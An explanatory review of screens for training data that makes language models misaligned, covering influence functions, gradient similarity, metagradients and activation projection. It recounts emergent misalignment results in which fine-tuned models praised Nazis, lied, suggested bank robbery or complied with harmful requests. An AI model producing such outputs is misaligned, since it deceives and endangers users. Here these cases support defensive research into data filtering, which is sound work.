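# Gradient influence, activation projection and language-model judges as screens for training data that misaligns models

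## What misalignment-inducing data is and how a screen for it is tested

Misalignment-inducing data are training examples that make a language model more likely to show a harmful trait after training. A trait is a general tendency that shows up across many prompts, such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some of these examples are openly vile, and an ordinary content filter will catch them. Others are wrong only in a narrow, technical way, and a few contain nothing that a reader would object to. To remove such examples from a dataset, developers need a screen, a procedure that scores every example and flags the highest-scoring ones. Researchers have built screens that score an example by the gradient it would produce in training, by the projection of its activations onto a direction that represents a trait, or by a language model's judgment of it.

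### How post-training changes a model

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. The most common form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to give those responses a high probability. The loss for each response token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it, so the loss is large for an improbable token and close to zero for a highly probable one. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss.

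Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains on prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to human preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against it; *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both stages with a single loss. The loss on a pair is −log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)]), where Δ(y) is the log-probability of a response y under the model in training, minus its log-probability under the frozen starting model. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how tightly the loss ties the model to its starting point. A screen for DPO data has to score pairs because, even when the preferred response is harmless, the model can learn something bad from how it differs from the rejected response.

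The most informative test of a screen takes many separate training runs, and updating every weight of a large model in each run would take a lot of compute and memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds 16.8 million numbers, the add-on might be the product of a 4,096 by 32 matrix and a 32 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold about 262,000. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

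Activations are the numbers that a layer passes on while the model reads a text, and they reflect how the model represents that text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers that each pass on 5,120 numbers per token. A gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss on an example would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so an example's gradient describes the update that the example would cause, and we can compute it without making the update. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses gradients as a signal of how an example changes a model when its text looks innocent.

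### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of narrow data with broad effects is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in the data had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not include a warning about the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

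How often it did so depended on the questions. The original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) suggest in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the gap may reflect a selection effect, since the researchers picked the eight afterwards for their interesting answers.

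Two control datasets strengthened the original study's result, because neither produced broad misalignment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Since this second control shares its answers with the insecure set, the code alone cannot explain why only the insecure set produced broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teaching request gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write insecure code. This makes screening harder, because whether a response is bad training data can depend on the prompt before it.

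Later results have weakened the case for the teaching control. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but a rate of 7.1% when they wrapped those questions in a classroom framing like the one in the training data. The rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%. Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model did not show the expected higher rate for insecure code, which gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the teaching version. The secure-code control has been more reliable, with misalignment staying near zero in GPT-4.1 under both framings. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found some loss of alignment even from secure code, so they count only the difference between the insecure and secure models as emergent misalignment.

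Training data other than bad code can also misalign a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested this with 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one of the domains misaligned it, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is discouraging for any screen that relies on how bad an example looks.

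### Finding the examples that carry a bad label

All of these experiments label a whole dataset. The insecure set misaligns a model, but its 6,000 examples may not contribute equally, and some may contribute nothing. A screen can therefore be tested on whether it finds the examples that somebody has labelled bad, or on whether it finds the examples whose presence changes the trained model. Studies often do not distinguish between these tests.

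Finding labels is the easier task to measure. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, and recall is the share of bad examples that the screen flags. Both depend on how far down the ranking the flagging goes. Suppose a screen ranks eight examples, three of them bad:

| Rank | Label | Precision if flagging stops here | Recall if flagging stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | 1/1 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% |
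| 2 | good | 1/2 = 50% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 3 | bad | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% |
| 4 | good | 2/4 = 50% | 2/3 = 67% |
| 5 | good | 2/5 = 40% | 2/3 = 67% |
| 6 | bad | 3/6 = 50% | 3/3 = 100% |
| 7 | good | 3/7 = 43% | 3/3 = 100% |
| 8 | good | 3/8 = 38% | 3/3 = 100% |

AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a stopping point. It is the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one. Three bad examples and five good ones make 15 pairs here. The bad example at rank 1 outranks five good ones, the one at rank 3 outranks four, and the one at rank 6 outranks two, so the AUC is 11/15, or 0.73. An uninformative score gets 0.5. Reddy and colleagues used gradients to tell 6,000 insecure-code examples from 6,000 secure ones and obtained AUCs of 0.604 with a misaligned Qwen model and 0.865 with a misaligned Mistral model.

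Unlike AUC, precision also depends on how common bad examples are. If a screen catches 90% of the bad examples and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, its precision is about 95% when half the dataset is bad. When one example in a hundred is bad, precision falls to about 15%, so most of the examples the screen removes are good. A high AUC on a half-and-half mixture is therefore weak evidence that a screen will have high precision on a real dataset, where bad examples may be rarer.

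### Finding the examples that change the model

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) drew the same distinction between training examples that state a fact and examples that raise the model's probability of giving it. The two sets overlapped more in larger models. Even in the largest model, though, a little further training on examples that stated the fact changed the probability much less than training on examples chosen by a gradient score.

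In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner design. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical construction or fact, so they could check that the model had learned the property from those sentences. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented the facts, so the model could have learned each one only from the documents that stated it. There is no such guarantee for harmful traits, because a model can learn malice from many sources and may have been inclined towards it before fine-tuning began.

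The screen that best identifies bad data may not be the one that best reduces misalignment when used as a filter. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested screens on an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a safety classifier, separated the two with an AUC of 0.9998, against 0.9171 for a gradient score. But when the researchers removed the top fifth of the data by each ranking and trained again, the gradient score left the model slightly less misaligned than WildGuard did. The gradient score had removed less of the bad advice, but the bad advice it removed was more harmful.

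### The remove-and-retrain test

The direct way to learn what one example does is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Researchers call the difference the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it takes many training runs. To estimate the effect of just 50 examples, *LoRIF* (2026) trained one model on the full dataset and 50 models with one example missing from each, then repeated this for 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. The same procedure would take more than 300,000 runs for all 6,000 examples in the insecure-code set.

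Studies of screens therefore remove examples in groups:

1. Fine-tune the starting model on the full dataset and measure the trait on a fixed set of questions.
2. Score every training example and rank the dataset.
3. Remove the highest-ranked share, say 20%, and fine-tune the same starting model again with the same settings.
4. Remove an equal number of examples at random and fine-tune once more.
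5. Repeat the runs with several random seeds and compare the averages.

Some studies also remove the lowest-ranked examples. If the ranking is sound, the trait should grow stronger, because the remaining data is more harmful on average.

Step 4 is needed because shrinking the dataset can itself change how misaligned the model becomes, in a direction that is hard to predict. A shorter training run may leave the model less misaligned regardless of which examples the screen removed. It can also leave the model more misaligned. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the full data raised its misalignment score by 0.13, while fine-tuning on a random half raised it by 0.21. Only the difference between targeted and random removal can therefore be attributed to the screen. Paulo and colleagues also repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of training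 steps, and their results barely changed.

Seeds matter because training is partly random. The initial values of a LoRA adapter and the order of the examples vary between runs, so identical data yields a different model each time. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats the outcome of training as a random variable. Whether an effect appears can depend on the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Two models became misaligned with both seeds and three more with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure versions on a ten-point scale was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was. Paulo and colleagues used 12 runs per condition, combining four initialisations with three orderings of the data, and some of the differences they were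 trying to detect were about five percentage points.

A well-run test can miss misalignment if its questions are too narrow. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless chat. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the questions also told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% for that mixture and 22.3% for one with 20% insecure code. A screen that left that 20% in place would appear completely successful if tested only on the standard questions.

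### Grading the trained model

Another language model, the grader, usually measures the trait by reading the retrained model's answers. In the original insecure-code study, the grader scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded incoherent answers. Paulo and colleagues asked 44 questions ten times each, used the open model Qwen 3 32B to score the answers from 0 to 9, and counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned.

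Graders are usable but imprecise. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, scored 200 responses by hand and found a correlation of about 0.60 with their grader. Schreiber and Goldstein found the same correlation between two different graders, although one of them gave identical scores 94% of the time when run twice. Random errors largely average out over hundreds of answers, and a constant bias affects both the targeted and the random condition. Thresholds need more care. Nadaf's grader used only about ten distinct values, so the misalignment rate mostly measured how often it gave one particular score. Paulo and colleagues, however, raised and lowered their threshold and saw no qualitative change.

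A grader's job differs from that of a judge, which is a language model or safety classifier that reads the training examples and decides which to flag. A grader's mistakes make the measurement less accurate, whereas a judge's mistakes remove the wrong data from the training set. If a study uses the same model for both jobs, the same notion of harm determines which examples are removed and whether removing them is judged to have helped.

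## Scoring examples by their gradients

Gradient influence estimates the effect of a training example without retraining the model. It compares the gradient of the example with the gradient of the behaviour that developers want to prevent. An example gets a high score if a training step on it would make that behaviour more likely. The original method, the influence function, corrects this comparison for the effect of the rest of the training data. The correction takes a lot of compute, so most later methods approximate it or leave it out.

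### The influence function

Instead of removing an example, the influence function gives it slightly more weight in training and works out how the behaviour responds. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on an example z for a model with weights θ, and let φ(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the loss on a harmful answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive the formula in four steps:

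1. Give the example z a small extra weight ε. Training now minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the solution θ̂ depends on ε.
2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so (1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. This gives H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
4. By the chain rule, dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

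The last factor, ∇L(z, θ̂), is the example's gradient. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In directions where the loss curves sharply, a small move greatly raises the loss on the other examples, so one example can shift the solution only slightly. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the example's gradient in those directions. The behaviour gradient, ∇φ, then converts the change in weights into a change in behaviour. The sign is negative because training moves the weights against the gradient.

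The meaning of the result depends on what φ measures. If φ is the loss on a harmful answer, a negative influence means extra weight on the example lowers this loss and makes the answer more likely. The worst examples therefore have the most negative influence. Sindlinger and colleagues leave out the minus sign because they estimate the effect of removing an example, which corresponds to ε = −1/n. A screen can do the same, so that a high score marks a bad example. A screen that used the wrong sign would remove the least harmful examples first.

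For example, a model might have only two weights, a behaviour gradient of (1, 2), and a diagonal Hessian with entries 4 and 1. Example A has the gradient (2, 1) and example B has (0.2, 0.3). Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the first component by 4, which turns A's gradient into (0.5, 1) and B's into (0.05, 0.3). The influence is the negative of the dot product with the behaviour gradient, so it is −(0.5 + 2) = −2.5 for A and −(0.05 + 0.6) = −0.65 for B. Both examples promote the harmful answer, A about four times as strongly. In a dataset of 6,000 examples, removing A should raise the loss on the harmful answer by about 2.5/6,000, or 0.0004.

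The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither assumption holds for a language model. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train neural networks to convergence, and that the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, which leaves the Hessian without a usable inverse. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction, but this also changes what the formula estimates. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions for neural networks approximate the "proximal Bregman response function". This is roughly the effect of changing the example's weight and continuing to train the finished model, with a penalty for moving far from its current outputs and weights. That can differ from the effect of retraining from the start, which a remove-and-retrain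 test measures.

### Building the behaviour gradient

A trait such as malice has no loss of its own, so researchers must build φ from particular answers. The simplest choice is the loss on one harmful answer. Kowal and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer their evaluation questions, ranked the answers by how strongly they showed the trait, and averaged the gradients of the top answers. Using the top five gave much the same results as using only the top one. Reddy and colleagues collected a set of harmful answers, compared each training example with all of them and averaged the similarities. For dot products, this is the same as averaging the answers' gradients first.

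An average gradient over harmful answers also reflects whatever those answers share with harmless ones, so a training example could score highly just because it gives advice or is in English. Paulo and colleagues dealt with this by using good and bad answers together. They subtracted each question's mean score from the grader's score for each answer, then used the results to weight the answers' gradients. If three answers to a question score 1, 7 and 7 for alignment, the mean is 5 and the weights are −4, 2 and 2. The misaligned and aligned answers contribute to the behaviour gradient with opposite signs, so features common to all three largely cancel.

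Sindlinger and colleagues found that a contrast of this kind can be necessary. They measured each training example's influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and subtracted its influence on a minimally different incorrect one, "The boy hurt herself". Influence on the correct sentence alone was enough to find the relevant training data for two of their four grammatical constructions, but not for the other two, which included reflexive pronouns.

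### Approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, that is about 281 trillion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian by combining two much smaller matrices, one summarising the layer's input activations and the other the gradients at its outputs. Here, each would be 4,096 by 4,096, for a total of about 34 million entries. Inverting the two small matrices and combining the results gives the inverse of the approximation without building the full matrix.

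EK-FAC corrects K-FAC by keeping the directions it found but measuring the curvature along each of them again, which takes another pass over the training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions, and the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. Its damping constant for each layer was a tenth of the layer's average curvature. It validated the scores against the proximal Bregman response function, so the check did not show how well they predict the result of retraining.

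Once the approximate Hessian is ready, each training example's score is the dot product of its gradient with the product of the damped inverse Hessian and the behaviour gradient. As *Usable XAI* (2024) describes, this second vector is the same for every example, so it needs computing only once. Skipping parts of the model reduces the computation further. Kowal and colleagues used only the self-attention layers and, by default, estimated the curvature from 5,000 training examples. When they skipped more layers, the scores usually still correlated above 0.9 with those from all layers, though for medical advice and mathematics the correlation fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 at the largest gaps between layers.

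### Dropping the Hessian

If we replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, only the dot product of the two gradients remains. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives this score another way, using a method called TracIn that follows the loss on a test example during training. A gradient step on a training example z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, so the loss on the test example z′ falls by about η ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z). In a small classifier of handwritten digits, this estimate had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step.

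TracIn adds up these contributions over training. In practice it uses a few saved checkpoints, because computing gradients at every step would mean replaying the whole run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only a few checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. In the digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full score better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients become small once the loss has flattened. Paulo and colleagues nevertheless used only the last checkpoint for their lower-compute score. They randomly projected the gradients of each part of the LoRA adapter to 256 dimensions and compared the results by cosine similarity.

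### Cosine similarity and LESS

A dot product grows with the length of the gradients as well as with their alignment. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that a few outlier examples with very large gradients can therefore receive inflated scores. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, which leaves only the angle between the gradients. For A and B this reverses the ranking:

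| Example | Gradient | Length | With the Hessian | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| B | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

B's gradient points almost exactly along the behaviour gradient but is only about a sixth as long as A's, so an ordinary gradient step on B would move the model much less than one on A. A screen based on cosine similarity would remove B first, although A ranks as more harmful by the other two scores.

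*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selects training data to improve a chosen skill. It uses the cosine because selecting by dot product filled the dataset with short examples and clearly hurt performance. The dot product favoured short answers because an answer's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, and longer answers tended to have smaller averages.

LESS also adapts TracIn to Adam, the optimiser that developers normally use to train language models. Adam combines the current gradient with earlier ones and scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so the update can point in a different direction from the example's own gradient. LESS compares the behaviour gradient with this Adam update. Because the update depends on the training history, Xia and colleagues first trained a LoRA adapter for four epochs on a random 5% of the data. They then compressed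 each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix of random entries and approximately preserves dot products. For a target with several subtasks, they averaged the gradients within each subtask and gave each training example its highest score across the subtasks. The same procedure can search for harmful data if the target consists of harmful answers.

### SimpleLoRIF

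Storing even compressed gradients becomes difficult for large datasets, and so does inverting a Hessian for them. *LoRIF* reduced both burdens by exploiting the simple structure of gradients, and its experiments covered models of up to 70 billion parameters and datasets of up to 3.8 million examples. Reddy and colleagues simplified it further into SimpleLoRIF, which they designed for filtering whole post-training datasets. It scores an example as follows:

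1. Run the example through the model, then backpropagate through only the last four transformer blocks. Backpropagation computes gradients from the output backwards, so it can stop there and skip the rest of the network.
2. In each selected layer, apply random projections to the input activations and to the gradients at the outputs. Combining the results gives a 32 by 32 matrix, which stands in for the layer's full gradient.
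3. Approximate this matrix by the product of one column u and one row v. This rank-1 form takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024.
4. Compare the example with a harmful answer by computing (u · u′)(v · v′) in each layer and adding up the results. This equals the dot product of the two approximate gradients, and dividing by their lengths turns it into a cosine.

The researchers chose four blocks based on a test of whether the gradients could identify which mathematics problems a model could solve only after training. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, while six or eight added little. Four blocks may not be the best choice for harmful traits, since the test did not involve any.

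To filter a large dataset, Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe answers as the target. They grouped the answers into clusters by their gradients and scored each training example against its nearest cluster, whereas a single average over all the answers could have blurred together very different kinds of harm.

SimpleLoRIF also drops the Hessian correction that LoRIF had kept. Reddy and colleagues argue that a filter only has to rank examples, not accurately estimate how much each one changes the loss. But the correction can also change the ranking. Suppose the two-weight model has a third example, C, with the gradient (1, 1.4). Its dot product is 3.8, slightly below A's, but with the Hessian its score is 3.05, above A's. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the correction mattered in practice. K-FAC was the best of their three gradient methods at finding training sentences with each of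 the four grammatical constructions, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest overall. EK-FAC did not clearly improve on K-FAC.

### Differentiating through the training run

All of these scores are computed from the model at one or a few points in training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead computes the influence exactly, by differentiating through the training run. Each training example gets a weight wᵢ, normally 1, which multiplies its loss whenever it appears. The trained model's behaviour is a function of these weights. Starting from the trained model, the algorithm works backwards through every training step and adds up how much each weight affected that behaviour. The resulting derivatives, one per example, make up the metagradient.

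Computing a metagradient doesn't require assuming that training has converged or approximating a Hessian. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one metagradient is enough to predict the effect of removing any set of examples, by summing their entries and reversing the sign. Ilyas and Engstrom tested such predictions by removing random subsets and retraining. When they removed 1% of the instruction data for Google's Gemma-2B language model, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97. The existing methods they tried, including EK-FAC, did no better than chance.

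That result counts heavily against the cheaper scores, although the test is harder than screening. Random subsets of equal size differ only slightly in their effects, whereas screening requires finding the extremes. MAGIC also predicts how one particular model would have turned out on different data, given the same initial weights and data order. A developer who retrains with a new seed needs the average over many possible runs, which would require computing several metagradients. Cheaper gradient scores also vary with the seed. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from different seeds of the same model.

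MAGIC requires small changes to the example weights to have smooth effects on training, and many standard training setups do not meet this condition. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the calculation overflowed over the full training run of an 86-million-parameter model. Even after the researchers limited the size of the derivatives, the predictions correlated at only 0.17 to 0.22 with the results of retraining. Over windows of 100 steps in a 152-million-parameter model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99, while that of a gradient dot product from a single checkpoint stayed near zero. Fine-tuning runs should be easier because they are fairly short. Paulo and colleagues, for example, trained on 5,900 examples in batches of 16, or about 370 steps.

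### Matching on wording instead of meaning

Gradients depend on the wording of the answer used to define the behaviour, so training examples may score highly because they share that wording, even if they don't share the trait. Kowal and colleagues show this with a misaligned model's violent answer to a question about revenge. The answer also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech laws. When they grouped the training data by topic, the influence function gave the highest scores to generic topics such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Their variant, Concept Influence, replaces the answer's loss with the activation along a direction representing the trait, and ranked topics such as criminality and conspiracy theories highest.

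Sindlinger and colleagues measured a similar problem with facts. For each fact, they examined the ten sentences with the highest K-FAC scores in a model's Wikipedia training data. Only 19% mentioned both of the fact's entities, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. For reflexive pronouns, a simple keyword search returned only sentences with the right construction, but at most 30% of the top results from the gradient methods contained it. Some of the other results may still have helped. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could teach a model that "himself" fits "the boy".

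Surface similarity is a particular concern for emergent misalignment, where the training data and the harmful behaviour may share almost no words. But Reddy and colleagues found a separation when they used gradients to tell insecure from secure code. Shared vocabulary would not easily explain this result, because both sets were Python code and the harmful answers were about other subjects.

### Gradient size and text length

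Normalising the gradients does not remove the effect of text length. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the high-scoring sentences for facts had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the normalisation. In a very short text, a single matching name can determine most of the gradient's direction, and the cosine gives this gradient the same weight as any other. Short texts can therefore score too highly under a cosine, as they can under a dot product, where the cause is their large gradients. A screen that flags many short examples may be detecting length, so the lengths of the flagged and remaining examples are worth comparing.

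### Adding up the effects of many examples

Every method here scores examples one at a time, but a screen removes thousands at once, so using these scores to screen data assumes that the effects of examples roughly add up. Garima and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a dataset contains near-copies of an example. Deleting one copy is likely to change nothing, even though the copies together have a large effect. If fifty near-copies each had a leave-one-out effect close to zero, the sum of those effects would greatly underestimate the effect of removing all fifty.

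Even an exact derivative describes only small changes around the full dataset, and many tests of screens remove 20% of the data, which is a large change. MAGIC's predictions were almost perfect when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data, but they became less accurate as the share approached 20%. Paulo and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores cannot reveal interactions between kinds of examples. So even if a screen ranks every example correctly by its individual effect, removing the top 20% may not reduce misalignment as much as removing a different 20%.

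## Scoring examples by projection onto a trait direction

Activation projection doesn't use gradients. It runs an example through the model, records the activations at one layer, and takes their dot product with a trait direction, a vector that represents malice, sycophancy or another trait. The resulting score measures how far the activations point along that direction. Finding a good direction and deciding which activations to compare are harder than computing the score.

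### Making a trait direction

The usual recipe comes from a 2025 paper on persona vectors, which found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to models that have not yet had any post-training:

1. Write two opposing prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction.
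2. Let the model answer the questions under both prompts.
3. Have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended behaviour and for coherence, and keep only answers that pass a threshold on both.
4. At a chosen layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers of each kind.
5. Subtract one average from the other. The trait direction is v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻, where h̄⁺ is the average with the trait and h̄⁻ the average without it.

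The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as the topics of the questions.

A linear probe is the main alternative. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had a model write answers that would get the highest and lowest possible scores for a behaviour. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two sets apart from their activations. The regression learns a weight for each activation, and these weights, w, form the direction. A training example x gets the score

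s(x) = ŵᵀ(h(x) − μ), with ŵ = w/‖w‖,

where h(x) is the example's average activation vector and μ is the average over all training examples. Subtracting μ shifts every score by the same amount, so it does not affect the ranking. A probe and a difference of averages can point in different directions, because the regression can give little weight to an activation that varies a lot within each set, even if its average differs between them.

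Researchers can test a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes and checking whether the trait becomes stronger. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions from OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and these still steered the finished assistant. A developer can therefore find a direction in the starting model, before any fine-tuning has gone wrong. However, the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Two directions can evidently differ this much and still steer the same trait, so they could rank the same training data differently, and a successful steering test would not show which ranking is better.

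### Plain projection and projection difference

Let a(x, y) be the average activation over the tokens of a response y to a prompt x. The simplest score, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter, is the plain projection of the training response:

vᵀa(x, y).

The persona-vectors paper used a different score, the projection difference. It also takes the model's own response to the prompt, y′, and subtracts its projection:

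vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

The two scores can disagree. Suppose v stands for malice. Training response A is a villain's speech for a short story, and the model would write a similar speech if asked. Response B is a harmful tip in reply to a health question that the model would normally answer sensibly.

| Training response | Its projection | Projection of the model's own response | Projection difference |
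|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The plain projection ranks A first, whereas the projection difference ranks B first. The projection difference is closer to what training changes, because fine-tuning moves the model from the response it would have given towards the one in the data. The model already writes something almost as malicious on A's prompt, so it has little malice left to learn there, whereas on B's prompt it has to replace a harmless answer with a harmful one. Kowal and colleagues likewise criticize Vector Filter for giving high scores to data that resembles the model's existing output. They suggest that projection difference may have been the best score on two of their sycophancy datasets because the starting model was already somewhat sycophantic.

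The LessWrong post *where do llm values come from* notes that the model's own response may be an irrelevant reference point when developers fine-tune a base model, or when they train so heavily that the model forgets its earlier behaviour. For example, a base model asked a health question may continue the text with more questions. The difference between its response and the training response would then mostly reflect the change from continuing text to answering questions.

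### Projection onto a compliance direction

Projection difference also requires the model to write a response to every prompt in the dataset. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step. The paper studies ordinary instruction data that contains no harmful requests but still makes a model more willing to answer them.

To choose a direction, Zhang and colleagues first examined what such training changes inside Llama-3-8B. They built one vector from the difference between harmless and harmful prompts, and another from the difference between harmful answers and refusals to the same prompts. The two vectors were nearly at right angles in the middle layers. Fine-tuning barely moved the model along the first vector, and the model's activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts. The model moved much further along the second vector, towards complying with harmful requests.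 They therefore score each training example by its projection difference along this compliance direction.

They choose the layer automatically. For each layer, they calculate what share of the variation along the direction lies between compliant answers and refusals rather than within each group, and they use the layer with the highest share. This was layer 14 in both of their Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5-7B.

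The shortcut replaces the average activation of the model's own response with the activation at the last prompt token, which the model computes anyway. To support it, Zhang and colleagues took sets of compliant and refusing responses from seven datasets and compared their average scores with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant they were. The correlation was above 0.9 in all three models. The score can therefore detect compliance in a response, which is fairly easy when some responses are stock phrases of acceptance or refusal. But this result does not establish that the last prompt token is a good substitute for the model's own answer, or that the score predicts how much the model will change in training.

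A different method with the same name, from *DataShield* (2026), builds safe and unsafe subspaces from several safety-trained models, rather than using a single direction in a single model. Each subspace is spanned by several directions, and the method scores examples by how they align with both subspaces. It can also mask the unsafe segments of a response instead of removing the whole example.

### Scoring preference pairs

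Each pair in DPO data already contrasts an accepted response with a rejected one. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) used this contrast to trace a behaviour that OLMo 2 7B had learned during DPO. The model fulfilled some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but still refused them without the instruction.

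They first built a vector for the behaviour. From 8,000 generated prompts, they kept the 150 on which only the DPO model, and only with the formatting instruction, gave harmful answers. For each of these prompts, they subtracted the average activations of the SFT model's response from those of the DPO model's response. The average of the 150 differences is the behaviour vector b. A preference pair gets the score

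cos(b, a(x, y_accepted) − a(x, y_rejected)).

All the activations come from the SFT model, which reads both its own responses and the DPO model's. A positive score means that the accepted response differs from the rejected one in roughly the way that the DPO model's responses differ from the SFT model's. In the five highest-ranked pairs, with scores up to 0.59, the accepted response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, with scores down to −0.63, the accepted response refused and the rejected one complied.

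Goodfire also used steering to choose the layer. Of layers 16 to 26, layers 19 and 20 had the strongest effect. Adding the layer-20 vector to the SFT model made it comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly affected its responses to the same requests without one. So b represents this particular behaviour and not just general harmfulness. Building b requires responses from the DPO model, so the method can only be used after the behaviour has appeared in a trained model. The cosine ignores size, as it does with gradients, so a pair whose responses barely differ can outrank one whose responses differ a lot.

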